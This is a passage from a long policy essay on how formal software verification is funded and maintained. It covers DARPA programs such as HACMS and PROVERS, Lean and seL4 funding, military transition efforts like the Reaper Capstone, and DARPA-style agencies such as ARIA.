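| HACMS | 2012 | Build vehicles that attackers can't take over |
| CASE (Cyber Assured Systems Engineering) | 2018 | Help systems engineers design resistance to attack into a system |
| V-SPELLS (Verified Security and Performance Enhancement of Large Legacy Software) | 2020 | Replace parts of large old programs with verified code |
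| PROVERS | 2023 | Let ordinary developers build and maintain verified software |

CRASH paid for new hardware designs as well as proofs, and some of its researchers continued into the next program. The Yale group that verified the CertiKOS hypervisor was funded by both CRASH and HACMS. The table doesn't include every related program. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* lists ten, including one on certifying software and one on translating old C code into Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors.

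Azoulay and colleagues warn that short tenures make each ARPA program "an isolated endeavor", but DARPA's formal verification programs look less isolated because later ones worked on problems that HACMS left open. HACMS put old software behind seL4's partitions without fixing it, and V-SPELLS addressed that software. HACMS also needed experts to build its vehicles, so the shortage of experts remained a problem, which PROVERS addressed.

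The continuity has depended on a few people, though. William Martin managed PEARLS, the exploratory effort on proof repair, and then PROVERS, which grew out of it, according to SpaceWar's *Formal methods can be applied at large scale* (2023). Fisher is now at ARIA, and her successors at DARPA are not obliged to start another verification program.

### Inside PROVERS

PROVERS lasts 42 months and has three phases. DARPA (2023) justified the program by citing a "tipping point" at which better tools and training could make formal methods usable by developers who had never studied them.

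The program has four parts. Proof-engineering teams build the tools. Platform teams supply the systems to try them on, and DARPA planned to pair each tool team with one platform team. A red team attacks the results. A federally funded research center evaluates the program separately, a role HACMS did not have. The evaluator uses data from the tools to judge, for example, how much extra effort programmers need to use them. It also keeps the program's systems, tools and evidence so that a later program can find them easily.

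The test sensibly gets harder as the program goes on. In Phase 1, formal-methods experts may help as much as they like. By Phase 3, developers with a bachelor's or master's degree and no training in formal methods must use the tools on their own. HACMS never tried this, although its red team reported that non-experts misused the tools.

Each platform team also changes its system's requirements about eight times during the program, and its partner's tools have to update the proofs. This tests maintenance directly, but DARPA told applicants that the changes were not meant to be surprises and that proposals should describe them well enough to show a strong plan. A pair of teams could therefore choose changes that its tools handle well, whereas real maintenance includes unplanned changes such as urgent security fixes.

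The red team gets two to four weeks for each assessment, instead of the six it had in HACMS. That may be enough for a small system, but if the team fails to break in, the shorter time makes that weaker evidence that the system is secure.

DARPA has spread the money across companies and universities. Carnegie Mellon University's *Enabling Developers to Write Provably Correct Software* describes one group's grant, and Defence Leaders' *BAE Systems Secures $6M DARPA Contract to Advance PROVERS Program* (2024) reports another award. The published accounts so far are mostly plans like these, and they don't show whether ordinary developers can use the tools or how much proof people still have to repair by hand. The program is probably still running, since DARPA was answering applicants' questions in May 2023 and the BAE award came in December 2024. Some results may stay secret because the later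 phases can use classified systems.

DARPA designed PROVERS before general coding agents became good at writing proofs. By the time the program ends, the fair comparison will be between its tools and a general coding agent that anyone can rent.

### What one team carried forward

*Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* (Cofer, 2024) gives the clearest view of what carries over from one program to the next. Cofer leads a PROVERS team at Collins Aerospace, which, as Rockwell Collins, led the aircraft research in HACMS. Cofer presents HACMS and CASE as the starting point for the team's work.

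All three programs used the seL4 kernel and AGREE, a tool that checks whether the guarantees of one component satisfy the assumptions of the next. In PROVERS, the team plans to make AGREE's contracts easier to write and to link them to contracts on the source code, so that a guarantee in the design becomes a property to prove about the code. HAMR, a tool from Kansas State University and Galois that generates code from a model of the system, also carried over between programs.

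The team is replacing CAmkES, a framework for connecting components on top of seL4, with a newer one called Microkit, so HAMR's developers have to rewrite their communication code. They are also adding support for Rust, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon are working on Verus. Verus lets a programmer write specifications and proofs in an extended form of Rust, and automatic solvers do most of the reasoning.

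Cofer's plan does not include Ivory or Tower, the languages that Galois created for the HACMS drone. Rust has probably replaced Ivory, since it also offers memory safety and many more programmers know it. This is a loss for anyone who had built on Ivory, but the change seems reasonable. Ivory had shown that most of a drone's code could be written in a safer language, and a tool with a large community was a better choice for the next ten years.

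The seL4 proofs also survived, but they needed further work. Proofcraft, a company started by members of the original seL4 team, has the job of making them less dependent on experts. Moving the kernel to a new chip can currently mean adapting the proof by hand. Proofcraft plans to prove the theorem once for any platform that meets certain conditions. A tool would then extract a new platform's settings and check that they meet those conditions, which might require, for instance, that two regions of memory never overlap. Proofcraft also wants to separate the parts of the proof that apply to every processor design from those that depend on one design, so that less of the proof has to change for a new processor.

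A third item on Proofcraft's list is the proof of the kernel's redesigned handling of processor time. The seL4 developers were already working on that proof in 2017, the year HACMS ended, and in May 2024 it was still on the list of work to do under PROVERS. The proof is hard, so they might not have finished it sooner with a continuous maintenance budget, but the work outlasted HACMS and then had to be funded through a program with a slightly different purpose.

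### Who has the idea and who controls the work

Azoulay and colleagues compare funders by asking who comes up with the ideas and who controls the work once the money arrives.

| | Researchers propose the idea | Funder sets the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers control the work | Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), some programs of the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation | Gates Foundation, Chan Zuckerberg Initiative |
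| Funder helps steer the work | Venture capital | ARPA agencies |

They argue that ARPA agencies complement other kinds of funder but can't replace them. The history of verification fits this argument. The original work on seL4 and CompCert seems closest to the top left of the table, and HACMS, which built on that work, belongs at the bottom right.

The best-known evidence for leaving researchers alone comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, which compares HHMI's biologists with comparable scientists on grants from the National Institutes of Health. The HHMI investigators published more high-impact papers and moved further into new topics. HHMI lets its investigators change direction and tolerates early failure, while the government grants had shorter review cycles.

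The comparison has limits even within biology. HHMI chooses people it expects to do exceptional work, and statistical matching can only adjust for differences recorded in the data. HHMI also offers freedom and patience together, so the study can't show which of them helped.

A team halfway through a kernel proof needs a funder that won't cancel the work because the main theorem is still two years away. It has no use for permission to study something else. The HHMI study therefore supports long grants for first proofs like seL4's if patience caused its result, but has little bearing on them if freedom to change topic did.

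It is even less relevant to maintaining proofs. High-impact papers are a reasonable measure of success in biology, but adapting an old proof to a new processor is unlikely to produce one, even if many people rely on the proof. Freedom to change projects can also be a drawback, because everyone with proofs in a proof assistant is affected if its only maintainer loses interest, whereas a biologist who drops a project mainly affects one laboratory.

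### An organization with an end date

The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) is an attempt to pay for this neglected work. A focused research organization is a nonprofit that tackles one technical problem with a full-time team. *Convergent Research* (2023), the Sloan Foundation's record of a grant of almost $2 million, justifies using an FRO on the grounds that Lean still needed work on automation, speed and ease of use, and that academic incentives, in Sloan's experience, don't suit such tasks.

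Leonardo de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO) in July 2023 under Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up FROs. Lean FRO (2023) announced a five-year mission to make Lean self-sustaining, so the mission would end in the summer of 2028. According to Sloan's record, FROs disband after a few years, and there is a plan to spin out a Lean Foundation.

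The Lean FRO's first donors were the Simons Foundation International, the Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin. In July 2025 Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10 million. According to *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026), half went to the Lean FRO and half to a separate Mathlib Initiative, for the mathematics library that many Lean proofs build on. By October 2025 the staff list in *Report from the FRO* (Breitner, 2025) had about twenty names.

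Companies that depend on Lean have since begun to pay. Harmonic, an AI company that uses Lean to check its model's answers, gave $300,000. In July 2026 Amazon promised long-term support and called it the largest donation in the organization's history. Amazon gave no figure, but the claim implies more than Gerko's $5 million. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* reports that Amazon's Byron Cook and Shawn Bice want Lean developed outside Amazon because people find it easier to trust a proof when they can inspect the tools behind it. Lean's development is not fully separate from Amazon, since de Moura works there and also leads the Lean FRO. An independent foundation with many paying members would be more reassuring than one very large donor.

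The Lean FRO also works to a plan, but missing a target has milder consequences than it can at DARPA. Lean FRO (2025) promised a code formatter by July 2026, along with compiler changes that would let programs use memory more efficiently. Lean FRO (2026) still lists the formatter as something to ship. The compiler changes are to stay in design until early 2027, when implementation is due to start, because rushing such deep changes "would be a mistake". A DARPA manager might have agreed, or might have cut the compiler work to protect the schedule. Users of a proof assistant are probably better off with a late compiler than a bad one, although an organization that sets its own deadlines can also keep postponing them.

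The new roadmap covers six months instead of a year because the field is changing too quickly for a longer plan. The team decided not to build a debugger, which users often request, because AI agents are getting good at finding bugs without one. It is making Lean's tools work for agents as well as people, and hardening the kernel after a problem that it analyzed in a public post-mortem. None of this would make an impressive final demonstration, but a mistake in the kernel could cast doubt on any proof in Lean.

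The roadmap, which runs to February 2027, doesn't mention the planned foundation. That leaves less than a year and a half to arrange what happens in 2028. The Lean FRO could presumably use Amazon's money to continue past its original end date. This would suit Lean's users but make the organization less temporary than Sloan had described.

### Membership fees for seL4

The seL4 Foundation, a Linux Foundation project founded in 2020, has no planned end. Companies and universities with an interest in the kernel join as members and pay yearly fees toward its shared costs, so the funding comes from those who benefit and doesn't depend on any single donor.

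But far fewer organizations build products on seL4 than use Lean, and a major new proof costs much more than modest fees can cover. In 2021 CSIRO, the Australian science agency that Data61 belonged to, stopped supporting the group behind the kernel. Some of its members continued at UNSW Sydney and others started Proofcraft. Both organizations are on Cofer's team, so part of the work of extending and maintaining seL4's proofs now depends on a DARPA program with an end date. The foundation gives the kernel a stable home, but the kernel's developers still have to win contracts.

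### Regular checks or repeated renaming

Defenders of a series of programs can point to Cofer's team, which has had more than a decade of related work. Each new competition gave the team a reason to reconsider which tools were still worth the effort. Under long-term funding without these competitions, it might have stayed with Ivory out of loyalty.

The check is weaker than it seems, because a returning team in such a small field may face few serious rivals. The example also doesn't cover teams that didn't return. Collins can keep its engineers busy on other products between contracts, but a university group with three researchers and a half-finished proof may break up before a new program starts two years later.

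The complaint about renaming also has some truth. The proof about processor time appears in PROVERS under proof generalization and repair, although it mostly completes an old job. The renaming is harmless if the work gets done, but it becomes wasteful when researchers have to add unnecessary novelty to qualify for money to maintain something people need.

DARPA's account suggests that maintenance has suffered. In a longer paper with the same title as its list of programs, DARPA concedes that formal-methods tools are less polished than ordinary development tools and take more effort to adopt. On its web page, DARPA describes a "sustainable ecosystem" of such tools as a plan. The page also offers 13 open-source resources from DARPA programs. Nearly all are for handling data formats, and the main HACMS tools are not among them. DARPA says it will add more.

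The series works reasonably well for developing tools but poorly for maintaining them, even though maintenance is fairly cheap. Gerko's $5 million supports five engineers for three years, or about $330,000 per engineer per year if the project spends all of it. At that rate, the $106 million DARPA spent on HACMS would pay a team of five for more than 60 years. AI should reduce the cost further by handling routine repairs.

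DARPA could set aside 5% of a program's budget, about $5 million for HACMS, to maintain its tools after the program ends. Someone would still have to decide which tools to fund. In 2017, Ivory would have looked like an obvious choice because a drone's working code had been written in it.

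## Transition partners and the path to deployed systems

A well-maintained tool protects nobody until a working system uses it. DARPA's programs should end in transition, when a partner takes over the results to develop, use and maintain them. The partner, which might be a military service, a company or another agency, needs a problem that the technology solves, its own money, and engineers who understand the result well enough to change it. The Pentagon draws up budgets about two years ahead, so a service that first sees a technology at the final demonstration may not have money for it until after the research teams have disbanded.

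Some inventions have an obvious transition partner. *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) mentions ALIAS, a DARPA program that produced a Black Hawk helicopter able to fly itself. The Army's aviation acquisition office took over the program in December 2024. A partner for a verified kernel is harder to find, because the office that buys helicopters already has software that flies them, and a proof about part of that software doesn't make the aircraft faster or let it carry more.

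### Ten programs chosen at random

The best outside evidence on DARPA's transitions comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) covers the 150 programs that DARPA successfully completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. GAO could not reliably calculate how often their results had reached users, because DARPA had defined and recorded the outcomes too inconsistently. The definition matters because "transition" can mean that soldiers carry a device or merely that another laboratory has agreed to keep working on it.

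GAO instead picked ten programs at random and found four factors that had helped them. The two most important were military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to a research area of sustained interest to DARPA. Both were generally visible when a program started. The other two, collaborating actively with likely partners and achieving clearly defined technical goals, appeared only once the work was under way.

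Ten programs are too few to rank four factors with much confidence, and the sample excluded programs that DARPA had canceled. Demand is also easy to see in hindsight, since a service that has adopted a technology will say it wanted the technology. Still, the finding is plausible, and nobody seems to have produced a better one.

GAO also thought DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority. DARPA's leaders left the job to program managers, gave them little training for it and did not regularly assess their transition plans in program reviews. DARPA stayed out of most Pentagon schemes for moving technology to users because it found their requirements hard to meet within three to five years. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) quotes GAO's view that DARPA's programs generally try to prove "what is possible" and leave the refining to others. Buyers often want more mature technology than researchers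 are willing to fund, a gap that people in the field call the "valley of death".

GAO recommended that DARPA assess transition plans at its existing milestone reviews, train program managers more thoroughly and publish more technical data from completed programs. The Defense Department replied that DARPA's director already discussed transition throughout each program and that a dedicated office helped the managers. A team reporting directly to the director later took over that office's work. The department preferred short, tailored training that fit managers' brief tenures, and it refused to make DARPA use its "experimental" online catalog or other government data repositories. GAO later closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

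The point about training is fair, since a manager with four years to run a program can't spend many months learning how the Pentagon buys things. That limit is also a good reason to give the job to somebody who stays longer. The refusal to publish more is harder to defend for verification, because a potential user needs the tools, the proofs and an explanation of their assumptions.

### HACMS and the four factors

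HACMS ended too late to be among GAO's 150 programs, but it did well on two of the four factors. DARPA funded related work before and after HACMS, and the red team's attacks gave the researchers a clear goal, which the two aircraft largely met. Collaboration with future users was mixed. Boeing's engineers worked on their own helicopter throughout, but Fisher and colleagues say researchers began working with a wider set of transition partners only in Phase 3, after the earlier tests had gone well.

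The program's weakest point was demand from the military services. DARPA supplied the idea and most of the enthusiasm, and hoped that a successful demonstration would make the services want the technology. This is a reasonable plan for an agency whose job is to show people things they haven't thought to ask for. But if GAO is right that it is usually clear at the start whether demand exists, DARPA could have known in 2012 that transition would be the hard part.

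In Phase 3 the researchers ran transition studies, each with a military system program. The studies covered small tactical ground robots, add-on kits that let military transport vehicles drive themselves, the operators' interface to ships' control systems, networked weapons, and satellites. Every study ended with a report on which HACMS tools could help. Some also included a proof of concept, in which the tool builders often worked with the system's engineers to apply the tools to part of it.

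Working together like this gave some of the eventual users direct experience with the tools, which they could not have gotten from a report alone. But a study doesn't commit anyone to buying anything. DARPA reported in 2025 that it had since successfully applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, which match two of the five targets. It did not say that any unit drives those trucks or that the satellites are in routine service. There is even less public evidence of later work on the robots, the ship controls and the weapons. Some of this work may be secret, but no public record connects any of the five studies to a named system in regular use.

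Mills, the Army's adviser to DARPA's director, and colleagues argue for formal methods in their article, but they call the successes of the past decade "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services". One of those successes was a 2024 test on the MRZR, a light off-road vehicle, under a later DARPA program for repairing software whose source code is missing. They report that even a red team that had broken in could not make the vehicle do anything its operator hadn't approved. The HACMS quadcopter test had a similar result about nine years earlier. After the MRZR test, the Army still had to decide whether to use the technology.

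The same article says that Christine Wormuth, then Secretary of the Army, flew on the self-flying Black Hawk in July 2024. Afterwards she asked how the Army could stop an enemy from hacking such aircraft. DARPA's director told her about HACMS, a program that had ended seven years earlier and whose main demonstration had been on a helicopter.

### Parts for seL4

The seL4 kernel, which already runs in an approved military communication device, has had more success than the vehicles. But to build a product with it, a company also needs drivers for its hardware, network software and a way to fit the parts together. In 2014, the year seL4 became open source, DARPA called for small businesses to develop components for it. Federal law requires agencies like DARPA to set aside money for small companies, and the programs this money funds were the only kind of Pentagon transition program that GAO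 found DARPA using.

The call was a sensible use of that money. Small firms are often willing to build a driver or toolkit that a large contractor would consider too minor, and each finished part makes the kernel cheaper for the next customer. But the call didn't give any military program a reason to use the parts it funded.

### The Reaper and the Capstone program

DARPA's most direct attempt to find users is a capstone program it launched in 2024. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes the program as a set of projects, each about 24 months long, on systems already in operation, with DARPA and the military services sharing the cost. Each project should measure how much more resilient the software becomes and how much money, time and expertise the change takes. The findings will go into a "Best Practices Guide" for other programs.

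The Air Force was the first service to choose a system, the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone made by General Atomics. According to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025), testing a typical software upgrade to an older weapon can take 12 to 18 months. DARPA's tools can model the software's behavior directly from existing code, so engineers can find problems before the test teams receive a finished version. The tools can also produce some of the evidence officials need to approve the software.

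Faster upgrades are a better sales pitch than security alone, because a program office will notice an upgrade that arrives six months early but may never learn of an attack that a proof prevented. Dodds heard something similar from a company that cared little about the reliability of its high-assurance systems and a lot about the burden of compliance tests.

Oren Edwards, chief engineer of the Air Force division responsible for the Reaper, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*) that the tools would first analyze past versions of the drone's code, from the user interface to the flight controls. He expects this to show that the tools find flaws better than conventional testing does. Past versions are good for this comparison because the Air Force presumably knows what its tests found in them, how long the tests took and which faults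 turned up later. But analyzing them doesn't put verified software on drones that are flying missions.

The Air Force chose the Reaper because it had lower technical barriers than other systems and its organization was more open to the idea. That makes sense for a first project, but it means the results will probably look better than an average program could expect, and a guide based on willing teams may be little help in persuading unwilling ones.

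DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) reports that the Air Force lost dozens of Reapers in the war with Iran and now wants large numbers of a cheaper successor much sooner than it had planned. The Capstone could still produce useful measurements, but the Reaper has become a less attractive platform for investing in software that should stay secure for decades.

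The other services were slower to settle on a system. In June 2025 Kathleen Fisher, then at DARPA, told Breaking Defense that projects with the Army, the Navy and NASA would begin within a month or two (*DARPA aims to make defense firms 'much, much harder' to hack*, 2025). NASA was standing in for the Space Force. In September, Mills and colleagues wrote that the Army was still deciding and might choose a whole line of acquisitions rather than one vehicle.

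### Seed money and red teams

Alongside the Capstone, DARPA announced a smaller scheme, the Resilient Software Systems Accelerator. It offers seed funding to companies that make formal-methods tools if they team up with a defense contractor and find a military system to work on. Each project lasts 18 months. A red team attacks the system, the partners apply the tools, and a red team attacks again to measure the improvement. DARPA also wants to know how much work the change took.

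The Accelerator repeats the most convincing part of HACMS on a smaller budget. It also gives toolmakers a reason to find a partner at the beginning, when GAO says demand should already be visible. But its before-and-after design, like the HACMS tests, has no conventionally hardened system for comparison, so it can't show how much of any improvement came from formal methods.

DARPA has been looking for customers as well as toolmakers. Its *RFI* on resilient software asked for information about military systems that DARPA's tools and expertise could improve, which suggests that demand from the military services was limited.

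Neither scheme had produced much public evidence by late 2026. DARPA did not publish its call for proposals, *Resilient Software Systems (RSS) Accelerator* (2025), until September 2025, so an 18-month project could not finish before the spring of 2027. A 24-month project on the Reaper that began in June 2025 would end in the summer of 2027. *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), a set of slides by the Pentagon official in charge of advanced computing and software, dates the Capstone projects from 2025 to 2028 and describes them as still collecting data.

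Shull reports "over 20 successful transitions" of DARPA's technology to acquisition programs, and a 2025 assessment that found benefits for cost, quality and schedule on one product. In the slides, Shull names none of these transitions and doesn't quantify the benefits. The count may well be accurate, but without a stated definition of a transition, outsiders can't tell whether it includes offices that received a tool but never used it much. GAO had the same trouble with DARPA's records in 2015.

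### Why DARPA was still campaigning

HACMS ended in 2017. Eight years later its former manager, Fisher, was still trying to persuade defense companies to use the results. She compared their software to a house with its doors and windows open, and said that although the owners know how to lock up, "we are choosing not to use that technology".

She blamed complacency. The United States had not yet suffered a hack with destructive consequences for national security, so people assumed it never would. She pointed out that an enemy planning such an attack was unlikely to give warning by trying it early. Her argument is a strong reason to take the risk seriously, but a program office can't use it to decide how much to spend on proofs and how much on other ways to address the risk.

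HACMS also left that question open. Its tests measured whether attackers could get in, and nobody set out to measure what the same protection would cost on an ordinary defense program, with ordinary engineers and a delivery date. Edwards complains of a "misperception" that a program must invest massively before it sees any benefit, and Shull lists the same belief among the barriers to adoption. They are probably right that the belief is mistaken for the lighter tools. For full functional correctness, it was accurate until AI began to write the proofs. The services had little published evidence to help them distinguish the two cases, though the Capstone should provide some. Oddly, DARPA began collecting these figures in earnest only after about a dozen years of work on the technology.

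DARPA officials also said in 2025 that formal verification tools were ready, while DARPA was funding PROVERS because ordinary developers still found such tools too hard to use. Both positions make sense if "ready" means ready for a team that includes an expert, but most defense contractors don't have such a team.

Rob McHenry, DARPA's deputy director, cited Amazon as proof that the approach works at scale. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the company had tried out early HACMS technology and then spread it through its cloud business, where it now helps to secure data and identify users. Amazon does use formal methods widely, but HACMS deserves only part of the credit. Fisher and colleagues describe how an Amazon engineer persuaded his coworkers to use model checking, a technique that automatically explores a design's possible states. They cite an account of that work from 2014, when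 HACMS was two years old, and don't connect it to the program. The engineer avoided the term "formal methods" and called the technique "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" so that people would listen with an open mind.

Amazon's example is also less encouraging for the Pentagon than McHenry suggests. Amazon writes its own cloud software, employs the engineers who maintain it and loses customers if it fails, so the need, the money and the skill are all in one company. For a military drone, the service that flies it has the need, an acquisition office controls the money, and a contractor employs the engineers. Each can reasonably wait for the others to act. A contractor that the government pays to find bugs, fix them and test again may lose work if verification succeeds.

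### What the new owner takes on

If all three agree to adopt a verified component, the contractor needs people who can work on the proof, and the acquisition office needs someone who can judge whether the contractor's theorem is worth having. Shull describes a shortage of such people in government as well as industry, and asks how to make the technology intelligible "to developers and decision-makers, not just to PhDs". The HACMS transition studies handled this by lending out the researchers who had built the tools, which works for a study but not for a fleet that will stay in service for 30 years.

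The contractor also has to keep the proof up to date. More than 80 Pentagon programs now follow a policy that requires them to deliver working software at least once a year. The policy helps teams fix bugs, but every release can break a proof. When experts did all the repairs by hand, a team might have had to choose between shipping late and shipping with a proof of last year's code. AI has made repairs much cheaper, though a contractor can't send classified code to just any commercial service. Somebody also has to notice when a new feature changes what the software is supposed to do, because the specification then has to be updated too.

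The next step is certification. The civil aviation standard DO-178 is largely about process, setting out what developers must plan, review, test and document. Fisher and colleagues say that it raises development costs dramatically. They suggest redirecting some of that effort to proofs, which might improve the software and save money. Since 2011, a supplement called DO-333 has allowed proofs to count toward some of the standard's objectives. But the developer still has to convince the certifier that the proof and its assumptions cover each objective for which it replaces the usual evidence. If the certifier isn't convinced and requires all the usual tests, the proof adds to the cost.

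Military software faces a similar hurdle. A system needs an Authority to Operate, in which an official accepts the security risk of running it. The official may have no training in logic and will take some of the blame if the system fails. Familiar test reports can look safer to that person than a theorem, even if the theorem rules out far more attacks. DARPA's Automated Rapid Certification of Software program tried to help by automating the evaluation of such evidence. The Capstone projects also aim to speed up these approvals. That may matter more than anything they show about attacks, because faster approval would give program offices a self-interested reason to want proofs.

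### Writing proofs into contracts

The managers of HACMS hoped that military contracts would start to require proofs and so create demand for them. This had apparently not happened by 2026, since Shull's account lists the "absence of clear guidance that recognizes and incentivizes adoption" among the reasons formal methods have been hard to transition.

In its report on the defense bill for fiscal year 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee directed the Secretary of Defense to develop a strategy for moving DARPA's formal-methods research into production across the department. The directive requires only a plan, which was still a draft in May 2026. DARPA has gone a little further in its own funding calls. In *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), it calls formal methods its "preferred method" for making software resilient. In its *Request for Information*, it seeks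 comments on a draft guide to help applicants without expertise in formal methods write a plan for a resilient system. These documents affect researchers who want DARPA funding, but they don't bind the offices that buy drones and ships.

A contract also needs a requirement that the buyer can check. Most systems have no specification to prove the software against, so a buyer can't just require contractors to prove the software correct. Shull proposes five levels instead, and a program could start at a low level and move up.

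| Level | What the contractor would deliver |
|---|---|
| 1 | A description of the system's architecture, extracted automatically |
| 2 | Descriptions of all valid inputs at every interface |
| 3 | A certificate of memory safety for each module and for the whole system |
| 4 | Models of the system and proofs of stated properties |
| 5 | Specifications of functional correctness, with proofs of security against defined threats |

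The proposal is practical because the lower levels suit almost any software, tools can do much of the work, and an acquisition office could check that it had received what it paid for. The lower levels would also have helped against real attacks, many of which exploit faulty handling of inputs and memory. However, the labels overstate the protection. Shull's slides sum up level 3 as "no data corruption, no data leakage", but a memory-safe program can still send a secret to the wrong person if its designers were wrong about who should receive it.

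The levels could also create demand for work other than proofs. The slides list Rust among the technologies for level 3, and a contractor could get most of the way to that level by writing new code in Rust, without using a proof assistant. That would still be a large improvement for the military, but it would do much less to increase the supply of people who can verify a kernel, as the HACMS managers had hoped procurement would. At level 4, a contractor that chooses its own "stated properties" will be tempted to choose easy ones.

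In 1983 the Pentagon tried to encourage formal verification by publishing the Orange Book, a set of criteria for secure computer systems that reserved the highest grade, A1, for those with a formally verified design. Only a handful of products ever earned it. Verification was far more laborious then, and a company that spent years reaching the top grade could not count on enough sales to pay for the work. Proofs are now cheaper, but sales still depend on whether the military services will refuse to buy systems that fall short of the required standard, especially when they need them quickly.

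Industry may object less than expected. Shull reports that all the chief technology officers who attended a series of round tables in 2024 and 2025 supported stronger standards for cyber resilience. They may have meant it, although agreeing in a meeting didn't commit them to anything. A company that adds proofs voluntarily risks losing the contract to a cheaper rival, and a rule that binds every bidder removes that risk.

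Shull also plans to compare the cost and effect of formal methods with those of other security measures, a comparison HACMS never made. An acquisition office would need that comparison to justify a requirement that raises the price of a bid.

Major General Jake Kwon, an Army director of operations quoted by Mills and colleagues, wants requirements to include formal methods from the outset, because the Army "can ill afford to retrofit" weapons it has already fielded. The Reaper's successor gives the Air Force a chance to try this before anyone has finished the code. But the Air Force wants that drone cheap and soon, and it may write the requirements before the first Capstone results arrive.

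## How other agencies copied the model

Most of the agencies that have copied DARPA since 2002 have no equivalent of the armed services, which might buy what DARPA funds.

### Six copies

HSARPA and IARPA came first, and both had customers inside the government. The Department of Homeland Security launched HSARPA in 2002 to find technology to fill gaps in the work of its agencies, such as the Coast Guard and the Secret Service. IARPA serves the intelligence agencies and absorbed an office that the CIA had started in 1998, as Azoulay and colleagues recount. Congress authorized ARPA-E in 2007 but gave it no money until the stimulus act of 2009. Germany founded SPRIND, its agency for breakthrough innovation, in 2019. In 2022 the US created ARPA-H, for health research, and the UK passed the law that set up ARIA.

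| Agency | Budget | Managers' terms | Who selects projects | Independence | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | About $4 billion a year | 3–5 years | Managers, without outside reviewers if they wish | Separate from the armed services | Armed services |
| HSARPA | $500 million fund authorized for 2003 | — | — | Part of the department's science directorate | Homeland security agencies |
| IARPA | Secret | 3–5 years | Managers, with government reviewers | Under the Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence agencies |
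| ARPA-E | Roughly a tenth of DARPA's in 2018 | 3 years, renewable | Directors, with outside reviewers' advice | Director reports to the Secretary of Energy | No public customer |
| ARPA-H | $1.5 billion in 2024 | 3 years, renewable once | Managers, outside the usual peer review for health grants | Inside the National Institutes of Health, but its director reports to the health secretary | No single customer |
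| SPRIND | About €1 billion planned for its first ten years | — | Staff and expert juries | Company owned by the federal government | No single customer |
| ARIA | £1 billion over five years | 3–5 years | Directors, with the chief executive's approval | Separate public body with its own Act | No single customer |

Dashes mark gaps in the comparison. The agencies that copied the model kept the technical expert who runs a short program, and differ mostly in how much freedom that expert has and who is waiting for the results.

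Germany set up SPRIND as a company but left it subject to much of the ordinary law on public money. The German parliament loosened those rules only at the end of 2023, giving the agency more room to invest in firms and pay competitive salaries. Britain wrote most of ARIA's exemptions into the law that created the agency.

### ARIA's freedoms in law

Of the agencies that copied DARPA, the UK's ARIA matters most for formal verification. Fisher now runs it, and Safeguarded AI was one of its first programs. The government initially committed £800 million to the agency, according to techUK's *UK Government announces the creation of ARIA*. ARIA now has £1 billion over five years, or £200 million a year, which is about a fifteenth of DARPA's annual budget.

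The UK's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* has a section on "tolerance to failure" that lets the agency, ARIA, favor research with large possible benefits even when the work "carries a high risk of failure". This helps ARIA when auditors ask why a project produced nothing. ARIA can also choose between grants, loans, prizes and investments in companies, and its research contracts are exempt from the usual procurement rules.

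Ministers can't use their power to dissolve ARIA during its first ten years, which is long enough for two full rounds of programs. They could still reduce its government grant, and a later Parliament could repeal the Act. Ministers can also give ARIA directions on national security. ARIA must give them the information they ask for, even if it had promised to keep it confidential, unless data-protection law forbids the disclosure.

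The public has weaker rights to information about ARIA because the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover it, although separate rules on environmental information do. Westminster Brief's *ARIA* (2025) records that a minister told the House of Lords the agency publishes its answers to all requests under those rules. Ilan Gur, ARIA's founding chief executive, told MPs that the exemption was not a mandate to work in secret. ARIA chose to publish the proposals and contracts for a contested program on cooling the climate, but it could choose not to do so for another program.

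According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025), a transcript of the hearing where Gur spoke, the government approved a single business case for the whole agency. ARIA explains what each request for cash is for, but no official approves individual programs. This may be ARIA's most useful freedom, though it is the least visible. One MP, Kit Malthouse, asked about it in half a dozen ways, and Gur and ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, kept answering that nobody had interfered.

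### From an opportunity space to a funded team

ARIA recruits its programme directors in groups. About three-quarters of the first eight had mainly academic backgrounds, so for the second group Gur looked for people from industry and start-ups. Directors usually arrive with a favorite idea, and ARIA made the second group come up with at least one other before pursuing the favorite.

Each program belongs to an "opportunity space", ARIA's term for an important area that too few people are exploring. Alex Obadia's space, Trust Everything, Everywhere, seeks to extend the formal reasoning behind tools like encryption into the physical world. His program within it, Scaling Trust, aims to let AI agents negotiate securely and check one another's claims. Smaller seed grants support other bold ideas in a space.

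The director publishes a thesis for the program, collects comments, revises it and asks ARIA's executives for a budget. If they agree, researchers send in proposals and outside experts review them, but the director can overrule the experts. Gur recalled a reviewer who could not believe that ARIA would turn down the best-known person in the field. The director preferred a junior researcher whose idea was closer to the thesis.

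Every quarter, each ARIA program director asks whether each project still serves the program and whether its team is working hard enough. Suraj Bramhavar, who runs a program on cheaper AI hardware, moved to shut down two projects within six months. ARIA later doubled its investment in his program, adding a £50 million laboratory where start-ups can test new chips in complete systems.

So ARIA has all four elements of the ARPA model, which Gur knew from helping to set up ARPA-E. If the elements work best together, ARIA is a fairer test of the model than an agency that adopted only one or two.

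### Activation Partners

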